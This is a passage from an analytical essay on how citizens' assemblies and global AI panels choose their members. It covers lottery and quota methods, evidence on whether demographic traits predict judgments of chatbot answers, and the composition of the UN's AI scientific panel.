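Most organisers therefore use stratified selection, a lottery with quotas. They might require a panel of forty to have between 19 and 21 women, and a number of graduates close to the graduates' share of the population. Somebody has to choose which traits get quotas. According to *Creating pathways to just and sustainable food systems with citizen assemblies*, Climate Assembly UK, which six committees of the House of Commons commissioned, balanced its 108 members by age, gender, education, ethnicity, place of residence, urban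 or rural setting, and attitude to climate change. Attitude to climate change is an opinion, so the organisers mixed the politics of ideas with the politics of presence. Religion and disability were not on the list, and if disabled people decline invitations more often than others, quotas on the other traits will do little to correct the shortfall.

Even before the draw, the register limits who can be chosen. British Columbia's draw left out people who were not on the voters' list, such as residents without citizenship, although a month-long campaign led 75,000 people to register or update their details. No register of the world's population exists, so a worldwide draw has to start by choosing places, as the Global Assembly of 2021 did, and then find people in them.

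### Drawing a whole panel at once

Quotas make unequal chances of selection unavoidable. If graduates are half the volunteers but a quarter of the population, each non-graduate must have a better chance than each graduate. Flanigan and colleagues worked out how to get as close to equal chances as the quotas allow.

Earlier methods picked volunteers one at a time, at random, passing over anyone who seemed likely to make the quotas impossible to fill later. They usually found a valid panel, but they didn't control each volunteer's chance of being on it. For example, suppose six people volunteer for two seats, and the quotas require one man and one woman, and one graduate and one non-graduate. Three of the volunteers are women with degrees, and the others are a man with a degree, a woman without one and a man without one. Only four panels satisfy the quotas. Three pair a woman graduate with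 the man who has no degree, and the fourth pairs the male graduate with the woman who has no degree.

If the organiser draws the first person at random and then fills the other seat from whoever still fits the quotas, each woman graduate has a 22 percent chance of being chosen. Giving the four panels equal chances raises this to 25 percent. No lottery that meets the quotas can raise the lowest chance further, because improving the women graduates' chances would push the man graduate and his partner below 25 percent. Under equal chances, the man without a degree has a 75 percent chance, since three of the four panels include him.

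Real pools have far too many valid panels to list, so the 2021 method, called LEXIMIN, builds a short list. It starts with a few panels that satisfy the quotas and gives them the probabilities that maximize the lowest chance any volunteer has of being chosen. It then searches for the valid panel that would improve the result most, adds it, and recalculates. When no further panel would help, the lottery is provably as fair by this measure as any other over valid panels. If several lotteries tie, LEXIMIN picks the one with the highest second-lowest chance, then the highest third-lowest, and so on. Finally, it draws one whole panel according to the final probabilities.

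Flanigan and colleagues compared LEXIMIN with the older algorithm used by the Sortition Foundation, a British organisation that recruits citizens' assemblies. They used data from ten real panels of 20 to 170 members in Europe and North America. In nine of the ten, the older algorithm gave some volunteers almost no chance of being chosen. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4 percent. The lowest chance for any volunteer in that pool was 0.03 percent or less under the older algorithm and 2.6 percent under LEXIMIN. Across the ten pools, the lowest chance under LEXIMIN was between 26 and 65 percent of the average.

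The volunteers least likely to be selected under the old algorithm had several traits that were too common among the volunteers. Their low chance of selection more than offset their greater readiness to volunteer. Their chance was typically less than a hundredth of the average, but with response rates of 2 percent or more, even someone who accepts every invitation is at most 50 times as likely to volunteer as the average person.

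The method can also make the draw easy to check. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into a thousand panels numbered 000 to 999 and picked one by drawing three digits in public with lottery machines. Each volunteer could see beforehand how many of the thousand panels included them.

This makes the lottery fair among volunteers, given the quotas. Chances still aren't equal across the population, because people who never reply can't be chosen. The method also doesn't help decide which traits the quotas should cover. If the list omits religion, the software doesn't account for it when selecting the panel. A fair draw also doesn't settle who replaces members who later drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) addresses that problem.

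### Distance instead of quotas

Ebadian and Micha try to represent people proportionally without dividing them into groups beforehand. They use the core, an idea from research on elections and the division of public goods. On a panel of k seats for a population of n, any s people are entitled to choose s/n × k members. If the population is 1,000 and the panel has 20 seats, any 150 people are entitled to choose three. A panel is in the core if no set of people could use its entitlement to choose members who would represent everyone in the set better than the panel does. The rule covers every possible set of people, so nobody has to name the sets.

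Ebadian and Micha define "better" by treating people as points in a space where similar people lie close together. How well a panel represents someone depends on her distance from its closest member, or from the second or third closest if she wants two or three members like her. If only age matters, a forty-year-old who wants two members like her is represented better by a panel aged 20, 40, 40 and 60 than by one aged 30, 30, 50 and 50, although the average difference from her age is ten years on both.

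The method gives each person a share of probability equal to k/n, which is 0.02 in the example of 20 seats and 1,000 people. Circles then grow around everyone at the same speed. When the shares inside a circle add up to 1, which at first takes fifty people, the organiser assigns a seat to that circle and removes those shares. This continues until no shares are left, at which point exactly twenty circles have seats. A final draw picks at least one person from each of these circles while keeping every person's chance of selection at exactly 0.02.

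Ebadian and Micha prove that, whatever panel this method produces, no set of people could use its entitlement to cut every member's distance to less than a sixth of what it was. That guarantee is loose, but they also prove that no method giving everyone an equal chance of selection can guarantee better than a half. An equal lottery has no such guarantee, because it can draw the whole panel from one cluster. In tests on two sets of demographic data, the equal lottery did about as well as their method when people were well spread out, but often far worse when people formed tight clusters and wanted only one or a few panel members like themselves. The world's population is probably closer to the clustered case, since language, religion and region tend to go together.

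The difficulty is that somebody has to define the distance between people. Ebadian and Micha would build it from features that matter for the subject, such as gender, age, ethnicity and education. An organiser would have to choose the features and decide how many years' difference in age should count as much as a difference in religion. Being left-handed would bring two people closer only if handedness were a feature. People can object if a list of quotas leaves them out, but few could tell from a distance formula why a panel had nobody like them.

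The core doesn't guarantee balance on any single trait either. Ebadian and Micha note that an all-male panel could satisfy it in a population that is half women, so they suggest adding ordinary quotas. They also show how to apply the method to a biased pool of volunteers by treating each circle as a quota, but this requires knowing how traits combine in the whole population. A census may provide that data for one country, but nobody has it worldwide for languages, religions and disabilities together.

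### British Columbia's two extra members

British Columbia's assembly shows what organisers may do when a draw misses a group they care about. At each selection meeting, staff randomly drew one man and one woman for each of the 79 electoral districts from the people who were still willing. The files of the 158 members seemed to include no Indigenous people, though several had put their names forward. Staff then contacted every member to check, and found that one non-Indigenous member had legal Indian status through marriage and another member had recently discovered Métis ancestry.

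Chance alone would be a poor explanation for the absence of Indigenous members unless very few Indigenous people came to the meetings. If they had made up 3 percent of the people in the draw, a lottery with equal odds for 158 seats would have had less than a 1 percent chance of selecting none of them.

Jack Blaney, chair of the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform, asked the provincial cabinet for two more seats. In the news release *Citizens' Assembly request approved* (2003), he said that the assembly "must be seen as credible, fair, and working in good faith." Staff wrote to people who had attended the meetings without winning a seat and asked whether they had Indigenous ancestry. They then drew one man and one woman by lot from those with ties to an Indigenous community or organisation. So the organisers held a second lottery within a group they had named.

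They added no seats for the over-70s, who were about a dozen short of their share. Mansbridge's screen supports treating First Nations people and the over-70s differently. First Nations people could not vote in the province's elections until 1949, while no law had barred people from voting because of old age. Threshold presence supports it too, because about ten members were already over 70. Stakes give a weaker reason. The voting system the assembly later recommended would have enlarged electoral districts, which matters to everyone who lives far from a town, not only to remote Indigenous communities. Blaney's own reason is closest to Mansbridge's point about low legitimacy.

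The way the gap came to light is harder to defend. Staff found it because they had Indigenous people in mind and asked every member whether they were Indigenous. Nobody would have noticed the absence of a group that staff had no reason to ask about. Organisers who plan to correct a draw therefore need a list, made beforehand, of the groups whose absence they will check for, and a reason for that list.

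### Overlapping traits

An organiser who wants to leave nobody out cannot reserve a seat for every combination of traits, because there are too many combinations. Suppose they are filling a worldwide panel of 100, the size of the Global Assembly, and sort people into 6 regions, 8 language groups, 6 religious categories, 4 age bands, and disabled or not. That makes 6 × 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 2,304 combinations. Even if every member came from a different one, 2,204 would have no member on the panel. The average combination would include about three and a half million people, though some would include almost nobody and others tens of millions. Adding sex would double the number of combinations to 4,608.

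Quotas on single traits are much easier to meet, because the numbers of categories are added rather than multiplied. The same five traits need only 6 + 8 + 6 + 4 + 2 = 26 quotas, and each member counts towards five of them. For example, a blind, Tamil-speaking Hindu woman of seventy counts towards the quotas for her region, language, religion, age and disability.

Such quotas guarantee that the panel matches the population on each trait separately, within the margin the organisers allow, but not on combinations of traits. A panel of 100 with quotas of 50 women and 16 disabled people could meet both quotas even if all 16 disabled members were men. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) makes the same point, noting that a fair share of women and a fair share of young people do not guarantee a fair share of young women.

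Chance often prevents the worst cases. If half the disabled volunteers were women, for example, a draw would be unlikely to make all 16 disabled members men. In the largest of their ten pools, Flanigan and colleagues found that LEXIMIN and the older algorithm represented combinations of traits about equally accurately, and they had no reason to think that the older algorithm excluded combinations of just two or three traits. But that was only one pool, and it had 1,727 volunteers. If a pool is small, or nearly all its disabled volunteers are men, a draw can easily meet the separate quotas for gender and disability and still include too few disabled women.

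Organisers can add quotas for the few combinations they worry about most, such as women within each region, which takes only 12 quotas. Ebadian and Micha warn that this still leaves gaps. Quotas for gender and race together, with a separate quota for income, may still leave out high-income black women. Quotas also don't make members typical of their category. A quota for people without a degree brings in those who answer letters from strangers and can give up several weekends, and their views may differ from those of the people who did not reply.

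### One member or several

In the table of chances, a group counts as present once it has one member. Mansbridge thinks this threshold presence is enough in theory but that disadvantaged groups often need proportional presence in practice. Three of her four reasons are that members with minority views need company, that a group needs enough people to cover the committees, and that people within a group hold a range of views. She thinks the range of views matters most, because nobody knows beforehand where a discussion will go.

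The fourth is what she calls deliberative synergy. Members of a group can work out ideas together that none would reach alone, particularly ideas that go against the prevailing view. She adds that company gives members courage and also helps convince others that a view is widely held and not one person's quirk.

British Columbia's two extra members illustrate the points about committees and range. The assembly did much of its work in twelve discussion groups of ten to fifteen people, so the two could be in at most two groups at a time. The Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform announced in *Citizens' Assembly gets last members* (2003) that both were Nisga'a. The province has about two hundred First Nations, so the second draw added Indigenous members but not much range.

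An equal lottery seldom gives a small group more than one seat. A group with 1 percent of the population has about one chance in four of getting two or more seats out of 100, and one in sixteen out of 40. Proportional quotas don't help, because the group's share of 40 seats is less than half a seat. Mansbridge allows an exception, taken from Kymlicka, in which a group whose perspective would be useful may have one seat even when proportionality would give it none. Each of these seats reduces other people's share, so the organiser of a 40-seat panel can reserve only a few.

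Holding several panels solves part of the problem. If organisers drew ten panels of 100 and nobody declined, the chance that all ten would miss a 1 percent group is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about one in 23,000. The group would have around ten members across the panels, so someone who read all ten sets of recommendations could see some of the disagreements within it. But on most panels its members would still be alone or absent unless the organisers seated several of them together, which would require naming the group.

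## Do these traits predict different judgments about AI behaviour?

An organiser who reserves a seat for a group, or sets a quota for it in a lottery, usually expects its members to judge some things differently from everyone else. Researchers have begun to test whether this is true of judgments about AI behaviour by asking thousands of people to rate chatbots' answers or choose between them, and recording a few facts about each person.

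How much the results should matter depends on why the group has a claim. If Phillips is right that women bring experiences men would miss, a finding that women and men judge chatbots alike would weaken the case for including women. It would not affect the argument Dahlerup describes, that women should have half the seats because they are half the population. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,641 people in seven Western countries about using chatbots for emotional support. Among those who used them this way, gender made a small difference on only one of three measures, trust and privacy. Few people would conclude from this that an all-male panel should set the rules for such conversations.

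### Which criteria need a difference

The case for social salience depends most on whether it predicts different judgments about AI behaviour. The only reason to include groups on this basis is that people whom others treat as members learn things that outsiders don't. If that knowledge never changes what they think a chatbot should do, social salience still identifies groups but gives no reason to include them.

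About half of the case for including structurally disadvantaged groups depends on their seeing things differently from other members. Two of Young's four reasons for including oppressed groups, that the body learns more and that everyone has to defend their demands as just, fail if the new members see everything as the others do. The other two, that privileged people would otherwise set the agenda and neglect oppressed people's interests, hold even if both sides rate a sample answer the same.

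A group with a great deal at stake in a decision may want exactly what everyone else wants. Leaving its members out would then not change the result, but nobody could know that without asking them, and they might disagree about the next question. The case for including them therefore doesn't depend on showing beforehand that their views differ.

Past exclusion depends on it least. If a seat is redress for an old injustice, or a way to repair mistrust, it doesn't matter whether the member would rate an answer 4 or 5. Mansbridge's context of uncrystallized interests is the exception, since it rests on what members would add. (Anyone who claims redress must still show that a seat is the best form of it, which is harder if the member would change nothing.)

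*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites Hélène Landemore for the view that inclusive groups can outperform small expert ones because their members think in different ways. It also cites Benson's finding that the benefit of this variety shrinks as problems become larger and more complex.

### How much disagreement lies between groups

Suppose two equally large groups rate a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One group's average is 4 and the other's is 5. The standard deviation, which measures how widely ratings spread around the average, is 1.5 in each group.

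The variance within each group is the standard deviation squared, or 2.25. Each group's average is 0.5 away from the overall average of 4.5, so the variance between the groups is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The total variance is 2.5, and 10 percent of it lies between the groups.

If we pick one person at random from each group, the person from the higher group rates the answer 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.12. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that person gives the higher rating only about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. About a quarter of the higher group rate the answer below the lower group's average.

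A share of 10 percent also limits how much quotas can improve accuracy. The average rating of 100 people drawn by lot will typically miss the population's average by about 0.158 points. Quotas that fix each group at 50 members remove the error that comes from drawing too many people from one group, but this only reduces the typical miss to 0.150. Quotas on a trait that predicts little may still be worth having for legitimacy.

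### Country

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the main recent evidence on whether judgments differ by country. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) to match the national population on traits such as age, gender, education and region. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as a wedding toast or advice on talking to one's mother, and chose the best of four short answers. Three took different positions on a scale of values. The fourth was the default answer of a model made by Meta, where most of the researchers work.

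For 70 percent of the requests, the scale was one of two from earlier work on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (such as religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular and rational ones, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression. The researchers scored people by the answers they had chosen and found wide variation within each country, but the five countries were much alike overall.

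This is strong evidence against treating a country as a block of like-minded people, but weaker evidence that countries don't differ. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the everyday, non-political requests explain the similarity, because the same two scales do separate countries when people answer questions about God, abortion or national pride. An AI panel will spend more time on those subjects than on everyday requests.

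Some of the variation within countries must also be noise. If the two scales had equal numbers of requests, each person saw about seven requests per scale. The main analysis left out every case in which the person preferred the default answer, which happened between a third and three-fifths of the time, so someone's position on a scale often depended on only three or four choices. With so few choices, people choosing at random would also have spread out widely.

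The countries differed most clearly in the omitted choices. Americans preferred the default answer 61 percent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Differences between countries still account for only about 3 percent of the variance in these choices, calculated as in the two-group example, and even the American and Indian samples overlapped a great deal.

Zhang and colleagues then built the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can measure how far people disagree about the same request. Zhang and colleagues had found that 21 leading models gave much the same kind of answer to everyday requests, and that the positions the models took in English matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. They therefore asked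 a model to write several answers at once, reflecting diverse values, so the answers in the dataset differed more than usual.

That method matters for older studies, because a study can only record disagreement about the answers it shows people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people born in 75 countries talk to 21 models on subjects they chose, many of them controversial, and rate the replies. Zhang and colleagues showed that the replies in PRISM were too alike for standard training methods to learn either scale of values from them. PRISM may therefore understate how far people from different places disagree.

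Kirk and colleagues still found regional differences. Of the 21 models, one small model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than it did overall, and another ranked seven places lower in Asia. But they also found that the order of the top ten models became less clear in samples of only 100 people, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Amat-Lefort and colleagues come closest to measuring the share directly. After allowing for age, self-rated social standing and other traits, they found that country accounted for 4 to 6 percent of the variance in how users saw emotional support from chatbots. In the example with two groups, a share of 5 percent would mean that the person from the higher group gave the higher rating 63 percent of the time. The remaining 94 to 96 percent includes all other differences between people, so it doesn't support their conclusion that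 demographic traits drive most of the variation. The seven countries are also all rich and Western, and a wider set would probably differ more.

### Language

Community Alignment includes five languages, but language nearly coincides with country. In the YouGov survey the French participants read French and the Brazilians Portuguese, so the survey can't show whether a difference between them comes from language or country. India offers a partial test, because half of the Indian participants read Hindi and half English. But they read the language they preferred, and Indians who prefer English probably differ in schooling and income from those who prefer Hindi. A better test would assign bilingual people to one language or the other at random.

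The models' answers do change with language. In English, nearly all of the 21 models gave secular answers that favoured self-expression, while in Hindi some gave more traditional and security-minded ones. Hindi speakers may therefore get different answers from a system whether or not they want different ones. That difference could support a claim based on disadvantage, even without evidence that Hindi speakers judge answers differently from other people.

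### Age

The best evidence is for age. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through their employer, Prolific, which supplies research participants. Each person held the same conversation with two anonymous models and said which was better. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

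Ranks exaggerate small differences when models score similarly, and many of the lower-ranked models here were statistically indistinguishable. Participants also chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found that older people talked about elections and travel more than younger people did, so an age gap may partly reflect what people asked about.

The gap mostly concerns which model people liked better, which is a more serious limit for a panel on values. When Petrova and colleagues asked which of the two models did better on trust, ethics and safety, 65 percent of the comparisons were ties, compared with 10 percent when they asked which was better overall. Ordinary conversations rarely gave people much to disagree about on those points.

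In the survey on emotional support, being 65 or over had the most negative effect on all three measures. Amat-Lefort and colleagues asked these questions only of people who already used chatbots for support, most of whom were aged 25 to 44. This left out older people who had considered using chatbots this way and decided against it, so the true age gap may be larger.

Profession may divide people more than age does, though the figures here don't allow a direct comparison. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues asked 123 Americans and a safety expert to judge whether a chatbot's last reply was safe in each of 350 conversations, most of which people had written to provoke it. The expert and the majority of the Americans disagreed on 34 percent of the replies, nearly always because the expert saw a danger that the majority did not. A panel made up entirely of professionals,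 however balanced by age and country, might therefore call many more answers unsafe than the public would.

### Religion and disability

The studies differ in which of the five traits they list for their participants.

| Study | Country | Language | Religion | Age | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroyo and colleagues | US, India | English | No | Yes | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 75 birth countries | English | Yes | Yes | No |
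| Zhang and colleagues | 5 | 5, mostly one per country | No | Yes | No |
| Amat-Lefort and colleagues | 7 | 6, mostly one per country | Yes | Yes | No |
| Petrova and colleagues | US, UK | English | No | Yes | No |

Few studies have examined religion. Amat-Lefort and colleagues found that believers viewed emotional support from chatbots more favourably than non-believers did, and that which religion they belonged to mattered much less. This finding concerns whether people like the service, so it can't show whether Muslims and Christians would want different answers to a question about divorce or prayer. In PRISM, seven religious and seven non-religious participants happened to ask whether God exists, and people's ratings differed even though the question was the same. Fourteen people are far too few to show how much of that difference came from religion.

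None of the five studies lists disability among its participants' traits. If disabled people were as common in PRISM as in the world's population, about 240 of its 1,500 participants were disabled, but nobody can tell which ratings are theirs. An organiser who cites such studies to show that disability makes no difference is mistaken, because none of them tested it.

### Small gaps can hide a minority

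Even a well-measured small gap between groups is a poor reason to drop a trait, because the average can hide a large gap within one group. Suppose a chatbot explains a bus route with a map. Non-disabled people rate the answer 7 out of 10 on average, as do the 90 percent of disabled people who aren't blind. Blind people rate it 3 on average. The average for all disabled people is then 6.6, only 0.4 below that for non-disabled people. If the sample had equal numbers of disabled and non-disabled people, and ratings within each of the three sets had a standard deviation of 1.5, disability status would explain just over 1 percent of the variance. The answer would still be useless to most of the blind participants.

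A trait can explain little of the variance in ratings even when a small group differs sharply from everyone else. A group with 1 percent of the population could rate an answer 3 points below everyone else, twice the standard deviation within each group, and the difference would still account for only about 4 percent of the variance. The share of variance measures how much a trait helps predict ratings across the whole population, not how badly an answer serves a small group.

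Kirk and colleagues found something similar in real ratings. They repeatedly let a small sample of Americans choose a model for everyone, then looked at how much other participants had liked it. Samples of 100 white people tended to choose models with higher average ratings in the population than representative samples of 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. Judged only by the overall average, the all-white samples would have looked like an improvement.

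Quality checks can also remove dissenters. Aroyo and colleagues dropped 19 of their 123 raters, 14 of them men, for faults such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A rater who sincerely judged all 350 replies harmless would have looked much like one who wasn't reading, though most of the 19 may well have been careless.

### One member cannot stand for the average

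A large gap between groups would support a claim to presence, because leaving a group out would probably change the panel's conclusions. But it would not mean that one member could speak for the rest. The averages in the first example would have to be about 3.5 points apart, instead of 1, for a random member of the higher-rating group to give a higher rating than a random member of the other group 95 percent of the time. Differences between the groups would then account for about 57 percent of the variance, many times the shares that country accounts for.

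Adding members from each group makes the higher group's average more likely to come out ahead. With the original gap of 1 point, it would do so about 85 percent of the time with five people from each group, and 95 percent of the time with about twelve from each. A panel of forty could include twelve from each group for one trait with two categories, but hardly for nationality, which has many more.

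In *Whose Norms?* (2026), participants from several countries chose between options in scenarios set in their own country or in others. They agreed least with people from their own country when the scenario was set there. Perhaps outsiders rely on the same few stereotypes about a place, while people who live there know how much its customs vary. If so, an organiser who asks a panel's only Brazilian what Brazilians think may get a confident answer even when Brazilians disagree on the question.

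Groups also differ in how much their members agree with each other, though the ranking depends on the measure. Aroyo and colleagues found that Latino raters agreed most on one measure and white raters on two others, while multiracial raters agreed least on those two. Only 13 multiracial raters remained after the quality checks, so the result is tentative, but it does not support a rule that every group needs the same number of members.

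Defenders of presence can object that all these studies measure opinions, whereas on Young's account members of a group share a perspective. Two people may choose the same answer for different reasons, and a panel might need to hear both. The objection is fair, and Community Alignment could be used to test it, because annotators explained 44 percent of their choices in writing. Researchers could check whether people of different ages or countries gave different reasons for the same choice. If they did, similar ratings would be a poor guide to who should be present.

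Ratings also can't show which problems people would have raised on their own. In *Which Humans?*, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025) recall that many Americans couldn't make sense of HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, when it opened in 2013, partly because it didn't explain its insurance terms. They think that testing the site with a varied group of applicants could have uncovered the problem before the launch. Applicants who didn't know what a deductible was could have revealed it even if they agreed with the designers about everything.

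## Nationality and language on global AI panels

Organisers of a worldwide body usually consider members' countries first, even though country explains only a few percent of the variation in how people judge chatbots. Citizenship is easy to check, and governments notice when their citizens are missing. Language gets much less attention, although a member who can't follow the discussion can add little to it.

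### The UN scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the rules for the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the best-known body with a rule about nationality. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General had to propose people with outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, balanced by geography and gender, with no more than two sharing a nationality or an affiliation. The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The criteria do not include language, religion, disability or age.

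Each year the panel summarizes existing research on non-military AI for governments, without prescribing policy. It does not set the values of any AI system. A seat therefore gives a member some influence over which findings governments read, but none over how a company trains its models.

According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so up to about 50 member states had no applicant. The General Assembly appointed 19 women and 21 men in February 2026. The members elected the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

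The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists members of 37 nationalities, with two members each from China, Germany and the United States. By the UN's regional groups, 15 members come from Western Europe and Others (which includes North America, Australia, Israel and Türkiye), ten from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. About half come from developing countries, if Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are counted as developing.

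Nationality is a loose guide to where members have made their careers. Alvitta Ottley, the member from Saint Kitts and Nevis, teaches at a university in St. Louis, Rita Orji of Nigeria teaches at one in Canada, and Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal teaches at Princeton. They may know things about their home countries that colleagues from elsewhere do not, but under a nationality rule they count the same as someone who has spent a career in Lagos or Dakar.

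Other conditions narrowed the field as much as the nationality rule did. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for applications in English and offered no pay. Bengio later said that most members had two or three meetings a week while drafting the first report. Professors and company researchers can often attend that many meetings as part of their paid jobs, but nurses and freelance translators seldom can.

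### The American objection

The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Lauren Lovelace, speaking for the United States, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said governing AI was not for the UN to dictate. She added that her government would not give up authority to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and was concerned about the panel's "nontransparent" selection.

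The panel's defenders have a good answer to the first complaint, because the panel neither makes nor enforces rules. When governments questioned the co-chairs in June 2026, Bengio said that weighing countries' values and choices is "not our role" (United Nations, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). He leaves that to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of governments and other interested parties. He said the panel would quickly become politicised if it made recommendations.

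The worry about authoritarian influence is harder to dismiss. Members serve in a personal capacity, must disclose conflicts of interest, and publish findings that the UN does not review, but this does not show that a scientist can safely contradict the government of the country where she lives. Ukraine abstained because of the panel's Russian member, so at least one government saw a personal seat as partly a national one. Bengio described one safeguard, that no member could block the report but any member could have a disagreement recorded at the end. Nobody did. Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling" and admitted that consensus pulls a text towards the centre.

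Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the talks over the panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His side argued for a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and for a larger part in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any such channel. Both sides wanted to keep the panel independent of large technology companies, but four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel has yet to explain how it secures and demonstrates its independence.

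Ressa also said that national differences were not the hardest part, and that members from different countries agreed on the great majority of issues. This suggests that nationality matters little when trained scientists assess published evidence, but it does not mean that nationality would matter as little to a panel deciding what a chatbot should say about blasphemy.

### States, persons or need

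Everyone who negotiated over the panel wanted geographical balance, but people who want balance can still disagree about what to balance. Those who would treat states equally can appeal to the UN Charter, under which all member states are equally sovereign, and to the fact that each government will have to regulate AI on its own territory. Those who would treat people equally reply that AI systems affect people, and that a citizen of India matters as much as a citizen of Iceland. A third group would give the most seats to the places in greatest need, which is close to allocating seats by how much each place has at stake.

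The table shows how 40 seats would be divided under each view. Populations are rounded from UN projections for 2026. The last column uses the UN's list of 44 least developed countries as a rough measure of need and gives each country an equal share of the seats. The fractions show how close the rounding would be.

| Regional group | Member states | People (millions) | Actual panel | Equal states | Equal persons | Need |
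|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 1,580 | 8 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 54 | 4,760 | 10 | 11.2 | 23.0 | 10.0 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 330 | 3 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 33 | 660 | 4 | 6.8 | 3.2 | 0.9 |
| Western Europe and Others | 29 | 950 | 15 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 8,280 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The actual panel doesn't match any of the three. Africa's share of the panel is almost exactly its share of population. The share held by Asia and the Pacific is close to their share of states but less than half their share of population. The Western group has more than twice its share by either measure, probably because candidates needed an international reputation in a field that universities and companies in rich countries dominate.

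If the panel's 40 seats were divided by population, there would be one for every 207 million people. Only seven countries are that large (India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil), and together they would get about half the seats, including fourteen for India and China. The limit of two members per nationality prevents this, so it favours smaller countries, whether or not the negotiators thought of it that way. Dividing the seats equally among states would instead give Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same claim as India, and neither would get a whole seat because 193 states would be sharing 40 seats.

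Which countries count as most in need depends heavily on the measure. Nigeria, India and Pakistan each have many millions of very poor people, but they are not on the list of least developed countries, so the last column leaves them out. It also treats every listed country alike, as allocating seats equally among states would. If the organiser counted people without internet access instead, South Asia would gain seats and Africa would lose them. Either measure would give Europe and North America almost no seats, and a panel on AI with no members from the places where most leading models are made would miss a good deal of evidence.

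Smaller groups of states can avoid the problem by guaranteeing each one a place. In its call for experts to advise on the EU's AI law, the European Commission (2025) promised at least one and at most three nationals of each member state, as long as a qualified candidate applied. That is possible with about thirty countries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026) had an advisory panel to which 29 nations each nominated one representative, along with the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The 29 had equal standing, but more than 160 other states had no nominee of their own.

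For a panel that weighs evidence, having someone who knows each region's conditions matters more than how many seats each region gets, so a minimum for each region and a maximum for each country would be enough. If members vote on how models should behave, Mansbridge's argument for proportional presence applies, and counting every person equally is a better starting point. A fair panel would then have many Indian and Chinese members. Organisers could make this less alarming by drawing those members by lot, so that neither government chose them.

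### Who the public exercises recruited

Ordinary people have taken part in several exercises that were meant to be worldwide or to influence the values of AI models, though not all had both aims.

The Global Assembly of 2021 came closest to giving people equal weight. It met online to discuss climate change around the time of the UN climate summit in Glasgow. The organisers randomly picked 100 points on a world map, weighted by population, so about 35 of every 100 places should go to people in India and China. Local organisations near each point found people willing to take part, and a second draw chose 100 of them, balanced by traits such as sex and age. Nobody had to apply in English, and the local organisations interpreted for members and helped them get online. No government or company had agreed to act on the results.

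In Collective Constitutional AI (2023), Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about a thousand people to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Anthropic then trained a model on the rules that won broad support. Few public exercises have affected a model so directly. The organisers balanced the sample by age, sex, income and region, but every participant was an adult living in the United States, and the process was in English.

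The Collective Intelligence Project has since run the Global Dialogues, a series of online surveys and discussions about AI that is unrelated to the UN's Global Dialogue. Each round reaches roughly a thousand people in dozens of countries and several major languages. The project publishes the answers, but companies don't have to use them.

In its 2025 collective alignment exercise, OpenAI had about a thousand people in various countries rank possible answers to contested questions. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and changed some of the wording as a result. Participants had to work in English.

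In these four cases, the exercises that had more effect on a model recruited more narrowly. The two that led to changes in a model or its rules were both in English, and one was confined to a single country. Companies may recruit this way because translation costs money and a first trial is easier at home. But people in Brazil and Indonesia who were not consulted also use a model trained on American preferences. The UN panel, which is newer, has not consulted the public, though Bengio said it might set up a way to hear from experts and others outside it.

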